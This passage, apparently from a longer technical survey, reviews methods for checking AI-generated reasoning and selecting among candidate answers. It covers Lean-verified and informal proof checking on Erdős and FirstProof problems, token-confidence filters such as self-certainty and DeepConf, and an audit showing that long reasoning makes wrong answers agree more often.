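Part of the reason is that the base model was weaker than the one used for the other tests. But harder problems lower selective accuracy even when the verifier is equally good, as they did with unit tests. Excluding the 12 ambiguous responses, Aletheia returned no correct proof on 625 problems, and it returned a flawed one on 137 of them (22%).

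Suppose a system returns a correct proof whenever it can find one, and a flawed proof on 22% of the remaining problems. If it can solve 60% of the problems, 87% of the proofs it returns are correct, compared with 34% if it can solve only 10%. These percentages are close to the results for FutureMath and the Erdős problems, respectively, so the verifier need not have accepted flawed proofs at a higher rate on the Erdős problems.

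Withholding 488 responses still saved the mathematicians a lot of reading. They narrowed the rest to 27 for specialists to examine closely, and 13 of those solved the problem Erdős meant. Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature. Checking what Erdős meant and whether a solution had already been published took longer than any other step.

### What the checkers missed

FirstProof, released in February 2026, consisted of ten problems that research mathematicians had solved but not published. Aletheia answered six of them and solved all six, but this result combines two agents with different base models, and the team used its own expertise to choose the better solution to each problem. A user with only one of the agents would have had four or five correct solutions out of six.

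Both agents returned no solution for the same four problems, either reporting "No solution found" or running out of time. In one case Aletheia produced a solution, but a final review by Deep Think marked it wrong. That review could label a solution correct, wrong or fixable, and the model rewrote the fixable ones.

Three of the 12 solutions that passed this review failed with the experts, each for a different reason:

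- Agent A's solution to Problem 7 used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without the finiteness condition that the rule requires. The final review had called the solution fixable, and the error was still there after the rewrite.
- Agent B's solution to Problem 5 used an outdated definition of a technical term. The experts did not check the rest of the proof.
- Agent A's solution to Problem 8 was inadequate. Agent B's solution to the same problem divided the experts, with five of seven accepting it and two objecting that a key step lacked detail.

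Experts can disagree about the same proof. In the Erdős study, four of five mathematicians accepted the original solution to Problem 1051, and one rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after debating it. The measured error rate of any informal checker therefore depends partly on how strict the graders are.

A stricter checker isn't necessarily better. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checking agent on agent B's valid solution to Problem 7, and the checker did not validate the proof in any of three runs. It did better when the researchers supplied an unstated assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, but open problems have no reference solution.

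*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal test, run in May and June, with ten new problems and referees who didn't know which system had written which proof. A proof passed if any remaining errors were so easy to fix that nobody would need to review the correction. Between them, the four systems produced passing proofs for seven of the problems.

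The systems submitted 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and a technical fault prevented the other. The referees received four submissions for a problem in metric geometry, though no system made substantial progress on it. They often found that a proof covered routine steps in great detail but gave too little detail on the hardest one, or cited a paper that doesn't contain the claimed result. These errors can easily fool a checker that judges each line by how reasonable it sounds.

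### Searching in words and checking in Lean

Several systems from 2026 use ordinary language to find the proof and Lean to check it. *OpenProver* takes a formal statement from the user, looks for a proof in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and tries to repair whatever Lean rejects. If the mathematics is wrong, it goes back to the ordinary-language proof. It stops when it has a proof or has used up its compute budget. Different models can write the proof and translate it into Lean. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote the proof and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean.

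*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also writes the formal statement, using one agent that checks the statement in Lean and then compares its meaning with the original text. The statement of the main theorem then stays fixed, so that later agents can't make the problem easier. These agents split the proof into smaller claims, and Lean must confirm that the claims together imply the theorem before any agent works on them. The system returns the finished proof only if it passes both Lean's kernel check and a review against the informal argument.

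In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Of the 121 on theoretical computer science, 22 lacked complete Lean proofs. Turing Agent, running on DeepSeek models, completed three formal proofs related to those 22. The longest proof concerned how many random constraints make a logic problem unsolvable, and it needed 108 auxiliary results.

Systems that require a Lean proof can have low answer rates on open problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs in Lean, resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences (8.9%). But readers don't have to check those proofs for false steps, the way they had to with Aletheia's 200 responses.

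### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues had Turing Agent translate 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science into Lean. Lean accepted 97% to 99% of the statements, depending on the model, but only 57% to 62% were also faithful to the original, even though the agent had its own step for reviewing meaning. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, made the final judgments of faithfulness, so the lower figures also depend on an informal checker.

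One of the three completed proofs is of a different theorem from the original result. The original result is about number systems of every positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Turing Agent verified the counterpart for characteristic zero, where this never happens. The Lean proof is correct, and Chen and colleagues state the difference, but someone who saw only the problem's title and a report that Lean had accepted the proof could easily believe that the positive-characteristic result was verified.

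Misreadings were also common in the Erdős study. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant, often a trivial one. Lean would have accepted a proof of the same misreading. On Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the statement in the paper was itself mistaken. The team learned of the mistake only after consulting outside experts.

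Formal checking still reduces the reader's work, since an expert can concentrate on the statement and its definitions instead of every step of the proof. But a checked proof can be hard to understand. The AI system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 728 with a proof in Lean, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) rewrites that proof in ordinary language, with help from ChatGPT, because the original was hard to follow.

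Formal checking isn't yet practical for many research problems. Feng and colleagues point out in the Erdős study that only a tiny share of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system limited to Lean must formally prove most known results before using them, or find a way around them. When such a system returns nothing, the informal argument may still be correct, and the system may lack a formal version of a theorem that specialists have used for decades.

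## Filtering reasoning by the model's own token confidence

Unit tests, reward models and proof checkers all take extra work to build or run. A language model already computes token probabilities while writing an answer, so using them takes almost no extra work, and they are available even for questions that no test covers. However, they measure the model's confidence in its next token rather than the probability that its final answer is right.

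### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, start from the flattest possible distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Their score, self-certainty, measures how far the model's distribution is from this flat one at each position (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and averages the distance over the answer. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

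self-certainty = −(1 / (n × V)) × Σ ln(V × p).

The sum runs over every position in the answer and every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability of that token at that position.

The customer-support agent in the first section had four options with probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, which give a self-certainty of 0.60. At temperature 0.5 the distribution is sharper and the score rises to 1.83. Four equal probabilities would give 0. A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, and each counts equally, so the score depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the tokens that don't fit. The token the model draws has almost no direct effect on the score.

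Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and returned the one that scored highest on a confidence measure. On LiveBench-Math, accuracy was still rising at 64 responses when they selected by self-certainty, but it leveled off or fell after 16 with the four other measures they tried. One of these, perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities), also favored responses that never reached an answer, often because they repeated themselves.

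The table shows accuracy with 64 candidates on GSM8K, MATH and CRUXEval-O, a benchmark in which the model predicts the output of Python programs. There are no MATH results for the two reward models.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 82.1% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| Best perplexity | 87.8% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Highest self-certainty | 88.9% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
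| Majority vote | 91.0% | 63.4% | 50.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 91.0% | 64.1% | 50.9% |
| Reward model scoring whole answers | 89.9% | – | 39.6% |
| Reward model scoring each step | 95.2% | – | 48.6% |

Self-certainty alone is better than perplexity but does worse than a plain majority vote on all three benchmarks. The step-by-step reward model, trained for mathematics, is easily the best on GSM8K but does worse than the majority vote on CRUXEval-O. The other reward model does worse on that benchmark than taking the first usable answer.

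Self-certainty is more useful where a majority vote is impossible, as with programs, because two correct programs rarely have identical text. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, choosing among 64 programs by self-certainty raised Llama's accuracy from 19.1% with greedy decoding to 21.9%, and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 52.1% to 55.4%.

### Ranked voting

The weighted vote in the table uses only the order of the scores. With N candidates, the final answer of the candidate ranked r gets (N − r + 1)^p votes. If p is 0, this is a majority vote, and if p is very large, the top-ranked candidate's answer wins regardless of the others.

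Kang and colleagues illustrate it with a GSM8K problem about the price of 16 glasses. Ranked from highest to lowest self-certainty, six candidates answer 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. Choosing the candidate with the highest score gives 12.5 and majority voting gives 50, both wrong. With p = 1, the candidates cast 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in that order, so the correct answer, 64, wins with nine votes, while 12.5 and 50 get six each.

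The benefit over a majority vote is small, at most 0.7 percentage points in the table, and depends on p. With 64 candidates on MATH, p = 1.2 gives 64.1% accuracy, but p = 2 gives 60.0%, 3.4 points below the majority vote. Kang and colleagues recommend tuning p on a few hundred questions from the task.

Choosing the answer whose candidates have the highest average self-certainty becomes less accurate as the number of candidates grows. On MATH, accuracy falls from 46.9% with eight candidates to 32.9% with 64. This is probably because a common answer has an average near the middle of the range, while an answer that appears only once can beat it with a single score that happens to be high. More candidates bring more of these one-off answers.

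### Token confidence in DeepConf

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar score to reasoning models, whose candidates can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Its method, DeepConf, discards the least confident candidates before a vote and can stop generating a candidate partway through.

DeepConf uses only the k most likely tokens at each position. Token confidence is the negative mean of their log-probabilities:

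token confidence = −(1/k) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k).

Suppose k is 2. If the top two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.69. If they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005, their logarithms are −0.01 and −5.30, and the score is 2.65. The sharper distribution scores higher because its second token is very unlikely and so has a large negative log-probability. The top token contributes almost nothing. The score is still 2.65 if the model draws the 0.005 token.

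Because this score leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, it can rate a flat distribution above a sharp one, a fault that self-certainty doesn't have. With k = 2, fifteen equally likely tokens would score 2.71, more than the sharp distribution. Fu and colleagues' software uses k = 20, which makes the problem much less likely, but 1,000 equally likely tokens would still score 6.9, compared with 3.0 for 20. Models rarely produce distributions that flat in the middle of a calculation, so the fault probably has little effect on Fu and colleagues' results.

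### Looking for the weakest stretch

Averaging confidence over a long candidate can hide a short drop. Suppose one candidate has 20,000 tokens with a confidence of 15, except for a stretch of 2,048 tokens at 8. Its average is 14.3, so it ranks above a candidate that stays at 14.2 throughout, even though about a tenth of its reasoning had much lower confidence.

DeepConf therefore also computes the average confidence in a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, that moves along the candidate one token at a time. Fu and colleagues compare several ways to turn the results into one score:

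- the average over the whole candidate;
- the lowest window, which would be 8 and 14.2 in the example;
- the mean of the lowest 10% of windows;
- the tail, which is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

They chose the lowest windows because confidence often drops around words such as "wait", "however" and "think again", which they regard as disruptions that lead to later errors. This explanation is incomplete, because the models that Jurayj and colleagues tested became more accurate when the software kept adding "Wait" to extend their reasoning. Confidence can also drop where a model corrects its own mistake.

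After scoring the candidates for a question, DeepConf keeps the top 10% or the top 90%. It then takes a vote among the candidates it kept, weighting each by its confidence, and selects the answer with the largest total.

### Gains and losses from the filter

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates for every problem with each of five open models. They drew 512 at random, applied every voting method to them, and averaged the accuracy over 64 such draws. The models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, but the comparison of voting methods is well controlled because every method used the same candidates.

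The table shows five of the 23 combinations of model and test, then the average over all 23. AIME25 is the 2025 edition of the competition used in the earlier threshold experiment, and HMMT25 is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is harder.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Average, top 10% | Lowest window, top 10% | Tail, top 10% | Tail, top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6% | 84.3% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 69.9% |
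| DeepSeek-8B, AIME25 | 82.3% | 88.6% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 82.6% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 75.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9% | 80.3% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| All 23 combinations | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 83.3% |

The strict filter raises DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT25 by 14 points but lowers GPT-OSS-120B's by 4. A strong model has less to gain from filtering. GPT-OSS-120B's majority vote is already right on about 28 of the 30 problems, so filtering can correct at most two more, and it gives a wrong answer whenever the most confident candidates share a mistake. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to such confident errors, and the next section describes an audit of confidence-weighted voting that examines them more closely.

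The window scores seem to help mainly by limiting losses in accuracy. On HMMT25, the plain average does as well as the tail for DeepSeek-8B, but it lowers GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by almost 13 points, while the lowest window lowers it by less than one. Confidence at the start of a candidate doesn't help, since keeping the 10% of candidates with the most confident first tenth of tokens gives an average accuracy of 81.9%, below the majority vote.

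Almost all of the effect comes from discarding candidates. Keeping all 512 and weighting their votes by tail confidence gives an average accuracy of 83.2%, only 0.2 points above the majority vote. As in the earlier example with five responses, a large group of less confident candidates can still outvote a smaller, more confident one.

Repeating the draw 64 times shows how much the result depends on which candidates the model generates, but it doesn't add test problems. DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT25 amounts to about four problems out of 30, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss to about one. The average gain of 1.5 points over all 23 combinations is more reliable, although it counts the same few contests several times.

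DeepConf users must choose whether to keep the most confident 10% or 90% of reasoning traces, although Fu and colleagues present the method as needing no tuning. The wrong choice can lower accuracy by several points, and the best setting is sometimes in between. With the lowest-window score, Qwen3-32B did best on HMMT25 when the filter kept the top 25%, and Qwen3-8B got steadily worse on AIME25 as the share kept fell below 90%. A team would need questions with known answers to find the best setting for its own model.

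### Stopping weak candidates early

The online version of DeepConf applies the filter while the model is still writing:

1. Write 16 complete candidates and record the lowest window of each. Fu and colleagues call this the warm-up.
2. Set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the 16 scores for the aggressive version, or at the 10th for the conservative one.
3. Start further candidates, and stop writing any candidate as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
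4. Let the candidates that pass vote with their confidence as the weight. Stop when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or when the budget of 512 candidates runs out.

Step 3 works because a candidate's lowest window confidence can't rise as the text gets longer. Once it drops below the threshold, the filter will discard the candidate however the text continues. By contrast, a candidate's average confidence could still recover, and its tail confidence can't be measured until the text ends.

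The threshold is a rough estimate because the 90th percentile of 16 scores normally falls between the second- and third-highest, so it depends on very few candidates. This usually has little effect on accuracy. With DeepSeek-8B on HMMT25, one of the worse cases, accuracy was 76.8% with eight warm-up candidates, 77.6% with 16 and 78.2% with 32, compared with 79.0% when the filter could use all 512 complete candidates.

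The next table compares the online version with a majority vote over 512 complete candidates.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Conservative: tokens saved | Conservative: accuracy | Aggressive: tokens saved | Aggressive: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.8% | 23.5% | 70.0% | 64.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 82.5% | 28.1% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.1% | 56.0% | 97.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% |
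| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.8% | 32.0% | 93.0% | 76.2% | 92.0% |

Across all combinations, the aggressive version saved 43% to 85% of the tokens and the conservative one saved 16% to 59%. The aggressive version has the same weakness as the strict filter, and Qwen3-8B lost more than 4 points on AIME25 with it.

Much of the saving comes from stopping once 95% of the vote agrees, which an ordinary majority vote could also do without token confidence. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the majority vote used 200 million tokens. Early termination alone reduced this to 140 million in the aggressive version and 194 million in the conservative one. Adding the stopping rule reduced the totals to 66 million and 88 million. In the conservative version, early termination therefore saved only 3%, and nearly all the saving came from the stopping rule. Comparing these totals with a vote that always uses all 512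 candidates makes the saving from token confidence look larger than it is.

The method can save less with smaller budgets because the 16 warm-up candidates always run to the end, and with a budget of 32 they are half of the total. Checking for agreement before each new candidate also makes it harder to generate many candidates in parallel, so the method may reduce waiting time less than it reduces token use.

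### A relative threshold never abstains

DeepConf sets a confidence threshold for each question from that question's candidates. The top 10% of 512 candidates always contains about 51, however poor they are, and the vote selects one of their answers. DeepConf therefore answers every question, and passing the threshold only means that a candidate had higher confidence than most others for the same question.

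If all 512 candidates are wrong, no filter can select a correct one. If they all give the same wrong answer, they also reach 95% agreement at the first check, so DeepConf uses the fewest tokens on the questions where it cannot detect the mistake. Under high-stakes odds, each such mistake cancels the gains from 20 correct answers, and DeepConf cannot abstain.

The relative threshold also discards information that would help a system decide when to abstain. Kang and colleagues found that average self-certainty on MATH falls as problems get harder, for both correct and incorrect answers. A fixed threshold for all questions would therefore reject many correct answers to hard problems, which makes it a poor way to choose among candidates. But systems also get hard problems wrong most often, so a low score for the whole set of candidates is a sensible warning.

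A designer could add an abstention rule by returning an answer only if the final agreement reaches some minimum. Fu and colleagues don't test this. The rule would need a calibration set, and it would still let through mistakes that nearly all candidates share.

### Confidence that rises or falls

DeepConf uses a fixed rule to reduce thousands of token scores to one number. Two papers from May 2026 examine whether a candidate's trajectory, or how confidence changes along it, contains more information than that number.

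Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, split each candidate into ten equal parts and measured the change in average confidence from the first part to the last. For four open models on AIME 2025, confidence rose more in correct candidates than in wrong ones. With some models it fell in most wrong candidates, but with Gemma-3-27B it rose in both groups.

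Their voting method, Confidence Dynamic Gain (CDG), gives each candidate the score

average confidence + β × rise in confidence.

It then multiplies the mean score of the candidates that share an answer by the square root of their number. Suppose 300 candidates share a wrong answer and 150 share the right one, all with an average confidence of 15. Confidence falls by 0.5 in the wrong candidates and rises by 1 in the right ones. With β = 10, the mean scores are 10 for the wrong answer and 25 for the right one. The totals are 17.3 × 10 = 173 and 12.2 × 25 = 306, so the right answer wins. A vote weighted by average confidence would have favored the wrong answer by two to one.

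Four models each attempted four contests of 30 problems, for a total of 480 answers. Majority voting over 512 candidates got 332 right, DeepConf's tail score with the top 10% got 350, and CDG got 358. The subtraction matters, because replacing the rise with the tail confidence alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But CDG did worse than DeepConf for Gemma on AIME 2025, solving 12 problems to DeepConf's 14.

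The choice of models also favors the method somewhat. Wang and colleagues left out the Qwen3 family because its training controls entropy, which disturbs the pattern they rely on, and they ran GPT-OSS-20B without its high reasoning setting. DeepConf's worst losses in the earlier experiments were with Qwen3-8B and with GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort, so these results don't show whether CDG would avoid those losses. The weight β also differs between models, and estimating it requires some questions with known answers.

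Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from training. Reasoning models often learn from groups of sampled answers, and the training makes the tokens in correct answers more likely. Correct solutions can take different routes but end with the same result, so training raises the probability of their final tokens most consistently. Wrong answers vary more. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, and one of the paper's own checks does not fit it well. Leaving out the tokens of the box that holds the final answer changed about 1% of the selections, although the theory suggests the signal there should be strong. The sentences just before the box may converge in the same way, which would reconcile this result with the theory.

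### The same filters with 128 candidates

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network called NeuralConf to estimate the probability that a candidate answer is correct. Its only input is the confidence values of the candidate's last 2,048 tokens, without the question or the text. They trained it on 600 questions from each of three benchmarks and tested it on 300 others. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated 128 candidates per question.

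| Votes counted | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Top 90% by tail confidence | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| All, weighted by NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

The 90% filter changed the number of correct answers by at most one in 300. The 10% filter lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, with 21 fewer correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. NeuralConf did best, but it beat plain voting by only about two questions per benchmark.

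Liu and colleagues don't take this as a refutation of DeepConf, because a 10% filter leaves about 13 votes out of 128, compared with 51 out of 512, and they think 13 may be too few. That explanation is reasonable, but they could have tested it by keeping 13 candidates at random. If random selection did much better than the filter, the problem would be the confidence scores rather than the number of votes. Wang and colleagues report that CDG, which doesn't discard any candidates, kept its advantage with as few as eight.

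NeuralConf is much better at separating correct from incorrect candidates than at improving the vote. Liu and colleagues measured the separation on candidates pooled from all the test questions, so part of it may only reflect some questions being easier than others.

Both papers support the view of Fu and colleagues that the end of a candidate is the most informative part, but even there the signal can be weak. On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning with tempting wrong options, neither NeuralConf nor tail confidence did much better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. NeuralConf did substantially better with a 7-billion-parameter model.

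### Choosing tokens by estimated correctness

All these methods act after the model has sampled its tokens. In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that the sampling itself should change. Many sampling methods allow more variety when the model is unsure, on the theory that several continuations are valid. Li and colleagues think this is backwards for reasoning tasks, where they, like DeepConf, treat uncertainty as a sign of error. They say sampling should follow the estimated chance that a token is correct, not confidence alone.

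To estimate that chance, they fed models reference solutions and recorded how the models ranked the true next token. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave its top token a probability above 0.8, that token matched the reference 90.7% of the time, and the second-ranked token matched it 3.9% of the time. At low confidence, no rank held the true token very often.

This last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a token counts as correct only if it matches the reference. If a step has ten equally good wordings, even a perfect model would score about 10% on each. The measurement therefore can't distinguish steps with several good options from steps where the model doesn't know what to write. In a second, more convincing experiment, Li and colleagues let the model sample only at steps within one range of confidence and made it take the most likely token everywhere else. Sampling at the least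 confident steps did not improve majority-vote accuracy and added few new answers. The largest gains came from sampling at steps where the top token had a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

They propose three rules:

- Greedy-Threshold takes the most likely token whenever its probability is below 0.3, and samples normally otherwise.
- Calibrated-TopK looks up how often each rank was correct at the current level of confidence, and samples only from ranks that reach 5%.
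- Calibrated-ε converts each token's probability p into an estimated correctness, 10^A × p^B, and removes tokens below 5%. It estimates A and B from the reference solutions.

With 32 votes on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 38.6% with unrestricted sampling, 40.6% with Greedy-Threshold and 47.1% with either calibrated rule. But removing every token with a probability below 0.05 gave 46.7%. Calibrated-ε gives a similar result because it is also a fixed probability cutoff, with a value that comes from data. As long as B is positive, setting a minimum correctness is equivalent to setting a minimum probability. The results support cutting off unlikely tokens much more strongly than they support replacing confidence with correctness.

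Greedy-Threshold's benefit also shrinks with better models. Added to unrestricted sampling, it raised 32-vote accuracy on GSM8K by 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it by 0.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. With the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, it raised the share of correct candidates from 48.7% to 55.2%. That improved voting accuracy with eight candidates from 83.3% to 88.0%, but with 32 candidates, accuracy was 92.6% with or without Greedy-Threshold.

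A later test with the same tiny Qwen model suggests that careful sampling can matter more than filtering when there are few candidates. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) reports that an eight-candidate vote on GSM8K scored 31.6% at temperature 1, compared with 33.4% for DeepConf and 32.2% for self-certainty. An equally weighted vote at temperature 0.6 scored 41.3%. Ten percent of eight candidates is less than one, so percentile filters have little effect at this size. A team with a small budget should probably tune the temperature first.

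## When wrong answers agree: an audit of voting and confidence weights

A majority vote works best when wrong answers differ. If three of eight candidates are right, the right answer wins when the other five all give different answers, but loses when four of them give the same wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often wrong answers coincide, whether long reasoning makes this more common, and whether confidence weights can correct for it.

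### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training data, size and much else, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 avoids this problem because a setting in its prompt template turns long reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes. The study also included two Olmo-3-Think models, which always reason, and two Gemma-3 models with no reasoning training. That makes eight models, counting each Qwen3 model once per mode.

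Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 candidate answers across all models. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME, AMC (an easier mathematics contest) and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond (four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (ten options).

Qwen3-8B still writes about 1,700 tokens per answer with reasoning off, compared with 7,100 with reasoning on. The experiment therefore compares short working with long working and doesn't test answers given without any working.

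### The collision index

The collision index is the probability that two wrong candidates for the same problem, drawn at random, give the same answer. If n candidates are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a,

collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose five of eight candidates are wrong and answer 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15. The index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6, and the wrong answer 12 beats the three correct votes. If the five wrong answers are 12, 12, 15, 18 and 20, the index is 0.1 and the correct answer wins by three votes to two.

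The table shows the average index over problems with at least two wrong candidates.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

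Even when the models answer without long reasoning, their mistakes are far from random. If they chose among the wrong options at random, the index would be 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro.

The index is higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be about 0.001. But the comparisons involve only two sets of weights, so they may not be independent. Four of the ten confidence intervals also include zero, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference.

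The two modes also fail on different problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers on 25 problems with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. The 25 could be the problems where a particular mistake is most likely, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

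The number of distinct answers is weaker evidence. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. Althoubi presents this as a direct sign of lost diversity, but the model also gave about 170 wrong answers with reasoning on, compared with 620 with it off. Fewer mistakes produce fewer distinct answers even if the mistakes are no more concentrated.

### Why voting still works about as well

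Long reasoning also reduces the number of problems on which concentrated errors can win the vote. If five of eight candidates are correct, the wrong ones can't win even if they all agree. Althoubi calls the share of problems with three or fewer correct candidates the danger zone. Averaged over the ten comparisons, this share falls from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on.

That average gives the 90 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 from MATH-500. Weighting every problem equally gives a factor of about 2.2, and on GPQA-Diamond the factor is only 1.4. The danger zone also includes problems with no correct candidate, so it is larger than the set of problems a vote can decide.

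The two effects of reasoning roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight candidates instead of taking one raises accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the other four. Voting corrected a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the reasoning models had only about a third as many to correct. The difference in gains is therefore not evidence that concentrated errors make voting less effective. Althoubi reported the threefold difference as a finding in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew it.

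A more direct test uses the problems with one to three correct candidates. Voting selected the right answer on 9.8% of these for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance, because the reasoning models had so few problems of this kind. The audit is good evidence that reasoning concentrates errors, but it doesn't establish that this makes voting less accurate.

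### High agreement on wrong answers

Shared mistakes do more obvious harm when a system uses agreement as a confidence score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The table applies one rule to the GPQA-Diamond results: return the majority answer if at least 80% of the samples agree on it, and otherwise abstain.

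| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Answer rate | Selective accuracy | Jeopardy odds, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 3 |

GPT-4.1 passes the threshold most often, but 48% of its accepted answers are wrong. Abstaining on almost a quarter of the questions raises its accuracy by only four points. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agree with each other less often, but their agreement is a much better sign that they are correct.

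These models date from 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in newer Claude models, in a small test of 48 questions with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so all these error rates are somewhat overstated.

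On multiple-choice questions, agreement can also come from a preference for certain letters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across orders for only 35% of the questions. Althoubi argues that such a preference can't explain the higher collision index, since both modes of Qwen3 share the same weights and prompt. But the preference could still be stronger in one mode. Shuffling the options in both modes would test this.

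The extreme case is an error that appears in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same wrong meaning. They counted such errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more. All the samples therefore agreed on a larger share of the errors that remained.

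Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The second figure follows largely from how self-consistent errors are defined. If all the errors have zero spread and 90% of correct answers do too, the expected AUROC is 0.45, because 90% of the pairs are ties, which count as half, and in the rest the correct answer has the higher spread.

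Scores unrelated to agreement also did worse. P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is correct, fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and a trained probe fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Combining the trained probe with a probe on a different model, which reads the first model's answer, raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

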